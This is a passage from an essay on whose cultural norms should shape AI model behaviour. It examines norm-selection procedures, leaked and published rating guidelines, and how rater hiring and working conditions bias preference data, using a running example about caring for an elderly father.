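Leibo and colleagues define a norm as behavior that a community encourages through a customary pattern of approval and disapproval. So a developer who studies local norms learns what people get praised and punished for, which may not be what they believe. Leibo and colleagues mention societies where it is inappropriate to discuss politics, so nobody finds out how unpopular the government is. They also cite research showing that women take on more than their share of thankless tasks at work, partly because others expect it. In places where daughters are expected to care for their parents, a model that followed custom would tell a woman to stay with her parents and her brother to take a job elsewhere.

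Dissenters also fare badly when a model follows their community's dominant norms. In Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, such a model would have advised Rosa Parks to give up her seat. Leibo and colleagues name Parks as someone who broke a norm in order to weaken it, and they accept that people once considered slavery appropriate. In 1995, the philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished the "external protections" a minority may need against the decisions of the larger society from the "internal restrictions" it may want in order to stop its own members from questioning its customs. Self-determination is a good argument for protecting a group from outsiders, but a much weaker one for helping the group control a member who has gone to a chatbot for advice.

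It can also be hard to tell which place's norms apply. Suppose the user and the father moved from Manila to Toronto twenty years ago, and the new job is in Berlin. Philippine, Canadian and German norms could all be relevant, as could those of Toronto's Filipino families, who may disagree among themselves. The model may receive only a question in English. Language is a poor guide to location, since Spanish is an official language in about twenty countries, and guessing from a name risks stereotyping the user.

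Local norms work best when the model knows the setting and the custom seriously harms no one. They are a good guide to how to address a professor, how to decline a second helping, and which jokes to leave out of a wedding speech.

### The user's own values

A developer can ask users what they care about instead of guessing which community they belong to. This serves migrants and dissenters much better than applying local norms does. Supporters of this approach usually want limits on it. Gabriel gives the example of John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they would harm somebody else. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise holds that a well-aligned system responds to the needs of both users and society, under principles that come from fair public deliberation.

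The father is the obvious difficulty because he has the most to lose and takes no part in the conversation. The harm principle doesn't settle whether leaving him is harming him or only declining to help him, and societies that expect children to care for their parents will often see it as harm.

The user may also have no settled values for the model to follow, since people often ask for advice because they are torn. If the model recommended the job because the question sounded slightly eager, its advice would mostly reflect the user's mood.

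A more basic objection is that starting with the individual's values already favors one side. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2023) describes a strand of Hindu ethics in which right conduct depends on a person's station, family and relationships, and quotes the scholar Arti Dhand's claim that "in the social world, there is no such thing as 'a person' per se." On this view, it is a mistake to ask what the user wants apart from the family. A user who thinks this way can tell the model that the family decides such things together, and the model can then help with that. But someone still has to choose what the model does when the user doesn't mention this, and if the model considers obligations only when users bring them up, its default treats independence as normal.

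### Agreeing on a procedure instead

If nobody can show that one set of norms is correct, a developer could try to show that it chose its norms fairly. Gabriel (2025) takes this view in *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk based on a paper written with Geoff Keeling. An aim such as "helpful, honest and harmless" gives too little guidance when several people's interests are at stake, and it doesn't justify the system to the people it affects. Gabriel and Keeling argue that AI should follow principles produced by a fair process. These principles could vary with context, so a medical assistant and a games companion need not have the same ones.

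Rawls's veil of ignorance is one way to imagine a fair process. People choose principles without knowing what position they will have in society, so they can't favor themselves. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) recommends using the veil to choose general principles rather than to decide individual cases, partly because the public can understand and debate a principle more easily than a large dataset of choices. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to want AI that is safe and under human control, and perhaps to oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose.

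People who didn't know whether they would be the parent or the child, or which tradition they would belong to, would probably reject both a rule that always favors the career and one that always favors the father. They might accept a rule that the model should set out both claims and find out more about the family. But this is a guess about a thought experiment, and someone with a firm religious duty to a parent could object to being asked to imagine having no religion.

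Real votes raise the question of who takes part. In a worldwide vote of individuals, India and China together would have about a third of the votes. If each country had one vote, Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, would count for as much as India. Steingrüber and Baum call this kind of difficulty a bootstrapping problem, because any democratic procedure makes assumptions, such as that all votes should count equally, that need justifying too. They also suspect that everyone affected by an AI system could agree on very little. If experts then add rules to make the system usable, the experts may be imposing values again.

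Neither problem is fatal. People accept the results of imperfect elections, especially when they can change the rules later, and a thin agreement may still be enough to set the limits within which users and communities choose for themselves. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreement people would reach through fair bargaining, since nobody has time to bargain over every case. These approximations depend on somebody's estimate of what people would agree to, so they lack the legitimacy of an actual agreement.

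An alternative to voting, proposed by William MacAskill and other philosophers, is that a person who is unsure which moral view is right should weigh each view by how likely it seems. Suppose a designer is 60 percent confident that the user's plans come first and 40 percent confident that duty to the father does. If the user's plans come first, A is worth 10 and B is worth 6. If duty comes first, A is worth 0 and B is worth 10. The expected value of A is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the expected value of B is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6. The designer should choose B, even though the view behind it seems less likely, because wrongly choosing A would be much worse than wrongly choosing B. Steingrüber and Baum think a method like this might let experts justify their choices without a vote. Gabriel is less hopeful, because people who start with other percentages will get other answers and have no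 reason to accept the designer's.

These procedures are distinct from RLHF. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), the research group MINT's summary of an article by the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, reports that they conclude neither RLHF nor training on written principles makes a model's answers legitimate where reasonable people disagree. Steingrüber and Baum reply that both methods put norms into a model, whoever chose those norms. A company could use either method to carry out decisions made by a parliament or by the company's founder.

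### Who drew up the list

In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) ask who has the power to make such choices. They use "coloniality" to mean patterns of power that outlasted colonial rule. They suggest that today's technology companies resemble the metropoles, the centers from which empires governed, while users and civil society are on the periphery. A developer who lets people on the periphery choose among five answers still controls which answers are available. Gabriel reports a similar imbalance in a survey of 84 AI ethics documents, which found Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia underrepresented.

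Varshney applies the critique to alignment, arguing that a company that sells access to a closed model decides what "harmless" means, and that communities can customize the result only superficially. Varshney also objects to the search for universal rules, citing Anthropic's use of the Universal Declaration in its early constitution for Claude as an example. Another objection is that companies write the rules as commandments, while many traditions teach morality through stories, dance or sculpture. In the Hindu tradition that Varshney describes, people facing a dilemma between a father and a son look for a similar father and son in the epics and reason from what happened to them.

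Varshney sets four requirements:

- Application developers should be able to adjust a model to their users' norms and local regulations.
- Values should come from the communities that will use the model.
- Communities should be able to express values in forms other than commands.
- All of this should be cheap enough for those communities to do.

One of Varshney's examples is UlizaLlama, which Jacaranda Health made by further training Meta's open model Llama 2 on Swahili text for users in East Africa.

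The proposal still leaves room for shared norms. Varshney explains that Hindu thought distinguishes common duties, such as telling the truth and not harming living beings, from duties that depend on context. For example, a doctor who believes in truthfulness may still lie to spare a patient a shock. The result is a set of shared norms with local exceptions, though the exceptions can go much further than most human rights lawyers would allow.

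Deciding who speaks for a community is a harder problem. Varshney acknowledges the oppression of Dalits, the people below the traditional caste hierarchy, and notes that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify hostility to Muslims. Local control of a model can give more power to groups that already dominate the community. Mohamed and colleagues warn against dividing the world into "West and the rest", and one of the approaches they describe is to ask who has been silenced and whose needs should come first. Developers can and should ask this within countries as well as between them.

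The critics' own position is awkward. Gabriel, Mohamed, Isaac and most of Leibo's co-authors worked at DeepMind or its successor, Google DeepMind, when they wrote these papers, and Varshney works at IBM. This suggests that the technology industry supplies a large part of the debate over its own power, including the criticism, though it doesn't make the critics' arguments wrong. Their critique applies to all five answers. It is strongest as a demand for a share in the decision, and less useful for working out what a model should tell users now.

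### Sorting the question

No single answer works for every request, and several of these writers expect a mixture. Steingrüber and Baum favor combining expert judgment with public participation. One option they suggest is to give some kinds of cases to experts and others to the public. According to *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, different moral domains will probably need different principles. A developer can apply this by splitting a request into parts and asking what kind of question each part raises.

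| Kind of question | How to recognize it | What should decide | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Evidence could settle it | The evidence, for all users alike | Admit uncertainty |
| Safety | A wrong answer could seriously harm someone, including people outside the conversation | The shared core | Keep the category narrow |
| Law | Statutes or courts settle it in a given place | The law where the user will act | Explain any law, but don't help violate basic rights |
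| Manners | A mistake would offend or embarrass, without serious harm | The user's wishes, then local norms if known, then the house standard | No demeaning anyone |
| Contested morality | Informed, reasonable people disagree | The user's own values | The shared core, with details set by a fair procedure |

Checking facts and danger first keeps a local custom from overriding a medical emergency. Manners come before contested morality because a developer can often respect both sides' manners while leaving the moral question open. The house standard matters most for manners, where a company's right to its own style is clearest. It also applies when the model knows nothing about the user.

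Sorting norms into categories also requires judgment. Steingrüber and Baum observe that moral, legal and social reasons interact, and that people disagree about which should prevail. A cartoon of a prophet may be bad manners to one person, a grave wrong to another and a crime in some countries. When reasonable people can't agree whether something is a matter of manners or morality, the developer should treat it as contested morality, because classifying it as manners would take a side in the dispute. Safety is the category most open to abuse, because a company could label every delicate topic unsafe and so go back to applying its house standard to all of them.

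### The father's care and a landlord's refusal

For the father, the factual part includes what care he needs, what it costs and whether he could move too. The answers should be accurate for the place where he lives. The safety part is whether he would be in danger alone. A model should raise this with users of every culture and ask whether anyone lives nearby. The law may also matter, since Singapore and India, for instance, let elderly parents claim maintenance from their adult children. Manners affect whether the model can speak bluntly about a parent's decline.

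The remaining question, whether the career or the father comes first, is contested. If the user has said that family duty matters most, B is the better answer because it helps them act on that. If they have said they've already decided to go, A is better. If they have said neither, both answers take a side too early. A better reply would set out both claims, ask what the user and the family expect, and mention arrangements that partly meet both. This reply isn't perfectly neutral, since someone who regards care for a parent as sacred may dislike seeing it listed beside a salary. But they can correct the model in one sentence, which is harder after a confident recommendation.

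A majority's norms can harm a minority. Suppose a landlord in an Indian town asks a model to help write a polite letter refusing a tenant for being a Dalit, as most owners in the town would. If the model followed only local norms, it would treat the request as a matter of manners and write a tactful letter. It would also write the letter if it followed the landlord's own values.

Sorting the request changes that. On the facts, a tenant's caste doesn't predict whether they will pay the rent. The letter would also seriously harm someone outside the conversation, who could lose a home because of their birth, so the shared core's ban on discrimination applies. India's constitution abolished untouchability in 1950 and made enforcing it an offense. The model should decline to write the letter, explain why, and offer to help the landlord choose tenants by income and references. It can still do this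 in the tactful tone that local manners call for.

Opposition to caste discrimination also comes from within India, which weakens any complaint by the landlord that a foreign company is imposing its values. B. R. Ambedkar, who was born into a Dalit community, chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, and Dalits have fought such refusals for generations. If the town were in a country with no such law, the refusal would still harm the tenant, but the developer could not cite the law as a reason to oppose it. The developer would be overruling a local majority and would have to defend that decision openly as a moral one.

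## Writing the rules, and where cultural assumptions enter the text

Once a developer has decided how its model should handle the father's care and the landlord's letter, it has to write rules that raters can apply. Guideline writers picture a particular kind of user, draw examples from lives they know, and often take their list of harms from their own country's law. Published and leaked rulebooks show where this happens.

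### The user the writers have in mind

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial version of a safety test from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that publishes tests for comparing AI systems. The test covers an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, and the paper gives the cultural and geographic context as "Western Europe & North America". The prompts cover three kinds of user: a typical adult, an adult who intends harm, and an adult at risk of suicide or self-harm. These user types do not vary by nationality, religion or family circumstances.

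People who write safety tests, like those who write rating guidelines, have to define a bad answer. If they state what they assume about the user, a developer in Lagos can tell when a good score may mean little for Nigerian users.

Most guideline writers leave their cultural assumptions unstated. Surge AI, whose clients include Google and OpenAI, hires contractors to train other companies' models. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) described 83 pages of safety guidance that Surge had left open to anyone with the link. Under this guidance, a chatbot must never give medical advice and should tell the user to consult a healthcare professional. That response, though reasonable for someone with a doctor nearby, amounts to a refusal for a user who lives a day's travel from the nearest clinic.

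The same assumption could determine the outcome in the father's case. If a guideline rewards practical suggestions for arranging care from a distance, answer A will do well wherever a family can hire a nurse or find a place in a care home. The suggestions are useless where neither is available, and a rater who has always lived near such services may not notice.

### Lists of harms and protected groups

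Vidgen and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on any one country's criminal law. They sorted dangerous answers into 13 categories, and the trial version tested seven of them with 43,090 prompts. They chose the categories partly because countries widely recognize the activities as crimes, and they left out minor offenses such as littering and speeding. They still listed prostitution under sex-related crimes, although it is legal in Germany and the Netherlands, which are both in the region the test was written for.

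For hate, they based their list of protected groups on discrimination law, citing official pages from the United States, California and the United Kingdom. They excluded hostility toward people for their profession, criminal record or political affiliation, reasoning that such discrimination isn't widely and internationally prohibited. But Article 2 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights forbids denying people their rights because of "political or other opinion". It doesn't mention sexual orientation, so a team that started from the Declaration would have protected people for their political affiliation but needed another source to protect gay people.

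A list modeled on American and British law also fits the landlord's letter poorly. India's constitution explicitly prohibits caste discrimination. Neither US federal law nor Britain's Equality Act makes caste a protected characteristic in its own right, so a rater would have to fit the Dalit tenant under race or religion, or conclude that the list doesn't cover the case. Vidgen and colleagues intended their categories to work across cultures, but acknowledged that nobody had yet tested this.

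The word "illegal" causes similar trouble. Surge's guidance forbids a chatbot to encourage illegal or violent behavior that could harm the user or other people. Futurism pointed out that "illegal" is vague when laws differ between countries. If a gay man asks for dating advice in a country that imprisons men for having sex with men, a rater there might mark a friendly answer as unsafe, while a rater in Spain probably wouldn't think of the law. The guidance should specify whose law counts and what to do when that law violates basic rights.

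### Worked examples

Raters learn a rule partly from its examples, and they can pick up features that the writers never meant to teach. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined 14 datasets for testing language understanding, which crowdworkers had written after reading instructions with sample items. The researchers counted patterns of two to four words that recurred in the samples. On average, a dataset's dominant pattern appeared in 72.7 percent of its sample items, and in 10 of the 14 datasets it appeared in more than half. The crowdworkers then reproduced the patterns in the items they wrote. The researchers regard their figures as underestimates because they counted only one pattern per dataset and ignored most paraphrases.

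The crowdworkers in these datasets were writing new text, so the result applies most directly to contractors who write model answers. Raters who choose between two answers have less opportunity to copy, and the study measured wording rather than values. But most guidelines have few examples, and those examples can easily share a moral. The specimen guideline's only family example favors a user who wants to leave medical school, so a rater who remembers it will probably choose A for the father's question, however the guideline defines autonomy.

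Examples can also depend on the language they are written in. Under Surge's guidance, a chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but may give a general explanation if the user asks how people break into office buildings. The subject, "I" or "people", is meant to distinguish a plan from curiosity. Japanese speakers usually leave out the subject of such a question, so one Japanese sentence could express both. To keep the distinction, a translator would have to add a subject that sounds unnatural, and raters in Tokyo would need some other sign of the user's intent.

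### Tone

*Project Omni* is an undated set of labeling instructions with no company name. It probably comes from a Meta project, because SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) used that name for work by Meta and the data-labeling company Alignerr. Raters compare two replies from a chatbot with an assigned personality and tick a box if a reply is "preachy", which the instructions define as moralistic, judgmental or lecturing.

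In one worked example, an active person is thinking of getting a dog. The preachy reply begins "If you are absolutely sure that's the pet you want" and lists four breeds. The preferred reply lists the same breeds but opens with "Having a dog is a wonderful experience!" The instructions label this second reply neutral, though it enthusiastically endorses having a dog. Many Muslims, who consider a dog's saliva ritually unclean, wouldn't find it neutral. The writers seem to have counted encouragement as neutral and hesitation as a moral judgment.

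A rater applying that standard to the father's question could easily tick "preachy" for answer B, because B tells the user what a son or daughter ought to do. Answer A also takes a moral position, but it encourages what the user already seems to want, so it is less likely to sound like a lecture. A rule that mentions only tone can therefore favor one side of a moral disagreement.

OpenAI's instructions are less specific about tone. Under one guide that Cox saw in 2026, answers should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm", so each rater has to decide how much warmth is appropriate. A blunt sentence about a parent's decline might strike one rater as honest and another as cruel.

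Writers can also leave questions of tone or style to people who know the answer. *Project Omni* lets a reply mix languages where the local community finds this appropriate, as with Hinglish (Hindi and English). It also reminds raters that Spanish varies by region. However, its corrected version of a badly garbled Spanish passage still contains "a la tiene" ("to the has") instead of "a la tienda" ("to the shop"). A Spanish-speaking reviewer would probably have caught this, and could also have checked the instructions for unfamiliar manners.

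### Sources that raters should trust

Raters who check facts have to be told where to look. A leaked spreadsheet listed the websites that Surge's workers could and couldn't use while helping to train Anthropic's Claude. According to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, which quotes Business Insider, the approved sources included Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while the banned ones included *The New York Times* and Reddit. Anthropic said that Surge had made the list without its involvement and that it hadn't known the list existed. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* adds that the spreadsheet stayed in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed it out.

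All of these sources are American, though the full list was longer. The bans may reflect legal caution rather than doubts about quality, since *The New York Times* has sued OpenAI and Reddit has sued Anthropic. If so, raters who took the list as a guide to reliability would have misunderstood it.

An American medical journal is a good source on how dementia progresses, wherever the father lives, but it won't cover what a home carer costs in Manila or whether a Philippine court can order a child to support a parent. If a list contains no local sources, raters can check an answer about care in Boston more thoroughly than one about care in Manila, and may prefer the Boston answer because it looks better supported.

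### The order of priority

The order of criteria often decides a close comparison. *Project Omni* asks raters to score each reply from 1 to 3 on qualities such as grammar, presentation and fluency, and a reply that scores 1 on any of them can't be preferred. Good advice in clumsy Thai would therefore lose to worse advice in fluent Thai. That may suit an entertainment chatbot, but for medical or legal questions it ranks polish above substance. This mainly disadvantages languages that models write badly.

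The instructions also tell raters how to handle "sensitive content", which includes anything about religion, politics or sexuality that may offend a reader. If only one reply contains such content, the rater should choose the other, provided that one isn't bad. Suppose answer B quotes the commandment to honor one's father and mother. A cautious rater might treat the quotation as sensitive and choose A without considering the advice, even though the quotation could be the most helpful part for a religious user.

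*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, by Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), gives a simplified scoring rule for requests that the model should refuse. A refusal with a short apology gets 7 points and loses one for each fault, such as judgmental language. A refusal that scolds the user and rambles therefore scores 5, while an answer with forbidden content scores 1.

Few people would object to that order when the request is for bomb-making instructions. Cultural disagreement enters through the list of what is forbidden, which the paper assumes the relevant stakeholders have already discussed and settled. The scoring rule then gives every item on the list the same absolute priority, including any that one society considers dangerous and another considers ordinary.

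### What the text leaves out

When instructions are incomplete, raters may have to rely on "personal biases", as Mu and colleagues show with an example from one of OpenAI's experiments. Some raters, comparing responses to users who had written about harming themselves, preferred those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Correcting the result often means paying for new ratings.

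The raters had a sensible aim, since a person in crisis needs a number to call. If they were American, they may have thought only of the number they knew; if not, they may have guessed that an American company wanted an American answer. Hiring raters from more countries would help with the first problem but not the second. A better rule would be: "Give a crisis number only if you know the user's country. Otherwise, ask where they are or tell them how to find a local number."

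Raters can follow such a rule only if they know where the user is. OpenAI's reviewers sometimes do. Cox found that their screen can include a summary of the user's earlier chats, which sometimes indicates where the person lives. Privacy advocates worry about this summary because most users don't expect a contractor to read it. Raters would need only the user's country to apply the hotline rule.

Guideline writers sometimes tell raters to rely on their own sense of what is acceptable. Surge warns raters in its guidance that if they mark an answer unsafe when they personally think it is fine, they may be "misreading the rules or overthinking it". This probably makes raters less overcautious, but it also makes their own idea of what is fine a test of whether they have understood the rules, and that idea depends on where they grew up.

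### What the rulebooks say about contested subjects

The following documents were written for different purposes. The first two are now mainly of historical interest.

| Document | A rule on a contested subject | Limit as evidence about a model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot (2022) | No stereotypes or hateful remarks; the chatbot must not claim opinions or religious beliefs | Sparrow never became a public product |
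| Meta's guidelines for Llama 2 (2023) | Deal with immediate danger first, then explain the risks, then add information if possible | Meta has since replaced the model |
| OpenAI's guidelines for reviewers (published February 2023) | On "culture war" topics such as abortion, describe viewpoints without taking a side | An excerpt, dated July 2022 |
| Surge AI's safety guidance (last updated July 2024) | Refuse an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda; allow an inoffensive joke about gay people | Surge says it was for internal research |
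| Meta's content risk standards (leaked 2025) | Allow some statements that demean people for a protected characteristic | Sets the limit of what is acceptable, not what is best |
| xAI's instructions to tutors, who train its chatbot Grok (reported 2025) | Look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" | Onboarding material, which tutors may have applied unevenly |
| *Project Omni* (undated) | Mark moralizing replies as preachy | Names no company or model |

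OpenAI told reviewers in its 2023 document that the model shouldn't side with a political party or judge one group as good or bad. xAI's tutors likewise had to avoid imposing an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, but CBS News reports that they were also told not to claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. This sensibly guards against false balance, since a debate about whether vaccines cause autism doesn't have two equally good sides, but it requires someone to decide which other debates are like that.

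OpenAI's document listed homosexuality among its culture war topics. Many people in the Netherlands would be surprised to see it treated as an open debate because they consider it plainly acceptable, and many in Uganda would be surprised because they consider it plainly wrong. The phrase "woke ideology" is just as culturally specific, since it comes from American politics. A tutor in Jakarta would have to learn what Americans argue about before applying it, and might then see it in Indonesian conversations unrelated to those arguments.

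The rulebooks conflict most clearly over demeaning speech, even though Meta's, MLCommons's and Surge's all prohibit hate. Meta's standards made an exception for statements that demean people for a protected characteristic. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, quotes the document as accepting a paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people". MLCommons counts demeaning remarks about a protected group's mental capacity as hate, so the same paragraph would fail its safety test, although several of that test's authors worked at Meta. Surge's guidance would have required a chatbot to refuse the comparable essay about gay people.

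Meta may have carried this permissiveness over from its social networks, where users write the posts. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor whom Reuters interviewed, distinguished between a company letting a user post troubling material and producing the material itself. A chatbot's developer produces the material, so rules written for content moderation may allow too much.

Meta's standards also let a bot write a false story that a living British royal has a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added a disclaimer that the story was untrue. The reasoning seems to be that the story does little harm if readers know it is false. That doesn't account for the insult, which matters most in some countries. Thailand punishes insults to its king with up to fifteen years in prison, and a user there who shared a similar story about him could be imprisoned even if it carried a disclaimer.

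The documents agree more on professional advice. DeepMind told Sparrow's raters that the chatbot shouldn't give medical, legal or financial advice. Meta's Llama 2 guidelines treated unqualified advice as a risk, and its later standards banned definitive advice in phrases such as "I recommend". The rule can still reflect cultural assumptions, because all of these companies operate where professionals need licenses and injured customers sue. A user who has no doctor may not share the companies' concern.

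### How far a rulebook explains a model

A rulebook is good evidence of what a company asked for. Meta confirmed that its standards, which ran to more than 200 pages, were authentic, and Global News reports that the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them. The standards allowed romantic conversations with children, in passages that Meta called erroneous and removed after Reuters asked about them. Meta also admitted that it had enforced the standards inconsistently, so even the people responsible for the rules couldn't infer the chatbots' behavior from the text.

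Surge's guidance is less clearly linked to a model. Surge described it as several years old, though Inc. found an update from July 2024, a year before the leak. Even a recently updated document may not have affected a commercial model. The source list's link to Claude is also uncertain. Anthropic denies any part in writing the list, but Surge's workers could still have followed it in work they delivered to Anthropic.

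Rules also change quickly, so a leaked copy might describe only a few weeks of ratings. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reports that a rater who worked on Google's Gemini through the contractor GlobalLogic complained that the guidelines changed too fast to enforce consistently. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google responded that ratings help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If that is right, a biased guideline could still affect which version of a model Google considers good enough to release, but the ratings wouldn't serve as a training reward as they do in RLHF.

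Leaks are also a skewed sample, because reporters quote the most shocking rules. Companies, in turn, publish the rules they are comfortable defending. Rules on ordinary family advice affect far more conversations but rarely appear in press reports or company documents.

### Three versions of the rule about autonomy

The rule in the running example is "prefer the answer that respects the user's autonomy". A writer who wanted to avoid the word "autonomy" might try something vaguer:

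> Prefer the answer that shows more respect for the user.

This favors neither answer, so raters have to decide what respect requires. Suppose the company sends the pair to 100 raters in each of two cities, and 70 choose A in the first city but only 30 do in the second. A reward model trained only on the first city's ratings would score A about 0.85 points higher than B. Using only the second city's ratings would reverse that result, so the company's choice of city would determine which answer scores higher.

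Another writer might remove the discretion:

> Prefer the answer that helps the user pursue their own goals, free from pressure by relatives.

Now A should win in both cities, because the rule describes a parent's need as pressure. If 90 of 100 raters choose A, its lead grows to about 2.2 points. Raters agree more than before, and a manager who looked only at agreement would think the guideline had improved. One way to expose the assumption is to write the opposite rule: "Prefer the answer that helps the user meet their obligations to their parents, free from selfish ambition." Raters could apply it just as consistently, and B would win. Most people in a California office would recognize that this second rule reflects one culture's view of the family, but they may need to see it before they notice that the first rule also reflects a particular culture's view.

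The third version depends on what the user has said:

> If the user has said what matters most to them, prefer the answer that helps them act on it. If they haven't, prefer an answer that sets out the user's plans and the father's needs, and asks what the family expects. Don't guess the user's priorities from their name, language or country. If neither answer qualifies, mark them about equal and write a better one.

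| What the user has said | Vague rule | Culturally specific rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Looking after my father comes first for me." | Depends on the rater | Probably A | B |
| "I've decided to go. I need help planning it." | Depends on the rater, probably A | A | A |
| Nothing about priorities | Depends on the rater | A | Neither; the rater writes a third answer |

The instruction to write a better answer matters because marking A and B as equal only teaches the reward model to score two one-sided answers the same. To teach it that a balanced answer is better, the company has to have raters compare the third answer, C, with A and B.

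The conditional rule is about seven times as long as the vague one, raters have to read the whole conversation to use it, and some will misapply it. It also still contains a value judgment, because it lets the user's stated priorities outweigh the father's when he isn't in danger. The safety criterion, which ranks higher in the specimen guideline, protects him only from serious harm. But a critic can find that judgment in the text and argue with it, which is much harder when the decision depends on raters' habits.

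### A checklist for a draft

The checks below apply to any draft guideline. The last column shows what they find in the specimen guideline.

| Part of the draft | What to ask | What it finds in the specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed user | Where does this user live, and what help can they reach or afford? | No country or circumstances, so raters will imagine their own |
| Definitions | Would people from another tradition define the term differently? | "The user's own goals" seems to leave out goals shared with a family |
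| Harms and groups | Which country's law or which treaty does the list come from, and whom does it omit? | Danger to a dependent adult counts, but loneliness or neglect may not |
| Worked examples | Which side wins in each, and do the winning answers share a moral? | The only family example favors leaving medical school |
| Tone | Could raters in two countries point to the same words as rude or preachy? | Tone is a criterion but has no definition |
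| Sources | Can raters check a claim about the user's own country? | No sources at all |
| Priority | If two criteria changed places, which verdicts would change? | Duty to family has no place in the order |
| Silence | What would a rater have to guess? | Whether anyone else can care for the father |
| Language | Does the rule still work after translation? | "Autonomy" may sound like a legal or political term |
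| Opposite rule | If the reverse would look biased, why doesn't the original? | "Prefer the answer that respects the family's wishes" would look biased to many of the same writers |

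## Choosing raters and reading their disagreements

Once a company has finished a guideline, it has to hire people to apply it. How it recruits, trains and tests raters largely determines which of them are still working a month later, and therefore which interpretations of the rule about autonomy remain.

### How a test selects one interpretation

Companies find raters through freelance sites, crowdwork platforms and outsourcing firms. They train new raters on worked examples, mix questions with gold labels into the work, and drop people who miss too many. Some testing is necessary to remove careless raters, but it can also remove people who understood the guideline and interpreted it differently.

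Suppose 200 people apply to be raters. Half think that respecting the user's autonomy usually means supporting the user's own plans, and half think it usually means helping the user do right by the family. The screening test has five family questions, and the designers' answer key favors the user's plans in all five. Applicants need four correct answers to pass. If people in the first half match the key 90 percent of the time and people in the second half match it 40 percent of the time, about 92 of the first group and 9 of the second pass. About nine in ten of the raters hired then share the designers' interpretation, compared with half of the applicants. Inter-rater agreement will look excellent because the test screened out most of the people who would have disagreed.

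That may suit a company that wants raters to apply its own judgment, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. A company that wants to know what people think can instead score raters only on questions the guideline clearly settles, such as whether they noticed that the user had already decided to go. Raters can still answer contested questions without those answers affecting their scores.

### Raters who can't afford to object

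Many raters live in poorer countries than the companies whose rules they apply. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina. They analyzed 210 instruction documents, interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients, and observed the work. They found that the instructions presented the clients' view of the world as normal, and that insecure work and dependence on the clients made workers comply with it.

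These workers have little legal protection. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) builds on Miceli and Posada's work and compares Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela. It describes a regulatory vacuum in which foreign platforms set and enforce rules to their own advantage. Workers depend on their families and neighbors for support. A rater in Caracas who thinks a rule makes no sense for Venezuelan users therefore risks losing income by objecting and gains nothing if the company agrees.

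This fieldwork predates ChatGPT and covers many kinds of data work, so it is only indirect evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. But it suggests that hiring raters in more countries won't bring in more points of view if they risk losing pay for expressing them. A company could let raters flag a rule as unsuitable for local users without losing pay, and have someone reply to them.

Working conditions might also affect the ratings directly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged strain may start to prefer different answers, perhaps those that offer more immediate emotional validation. If rested raters choose the more soothing of two answers 60 percent of the time, strained raters choose it 80 percent, and each group supplies half of the ratings, the company records a 70 percent preference for it. Hiring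 more raters under the same conditions would not change that figure.

This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and much less is known about people who compare ordinary answers. But some workers may move between the two kinds of task and still feel the strain when they switch.

### How much a rater's country explains

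When raters are free to give their own views, those views differ by country, but far more between individuals. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight cultural regions. Each participant rated 40 of 4,554 English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people in every region rated each comment.

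Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries, at 1.19, and Latin America, at 1.13. They were lowest, at 0.80, in Oceania and in what the researchers call the Sinosphere, which includes China. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the regional differences remained after the researchers accounted for age, gender or social status. They also remained when the researchers left out China, where the average was below 0.6 but participants were unusually concentrated between 30 and 50 years old.

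They then estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from each source:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Differences between individuals | 39.5% |
| Differences between countries | 2.9% |
| Differences between regions | 0.7% |

Part of the individual share probably reflects differences in how people use the rating scale. Someone who never goes above 2 will differ from someone who often gives 4s, even if both would rank the comments in the same order. The country share may also be too low, because all participants were fluent in English, and fluent English speakers in Cairo and Hanoi may be more alike than other residents of the two cities are.

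Participants also completed a questionnaire on moral values. Two of these values, care (concern about harm to others) and purity (concern about physical or spiritual degradation), partly explained the differences between regions. A person who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, but the country's average itself had no significant effect. A rater's own values are therefore more informative than their nationality, at least for offensive language.

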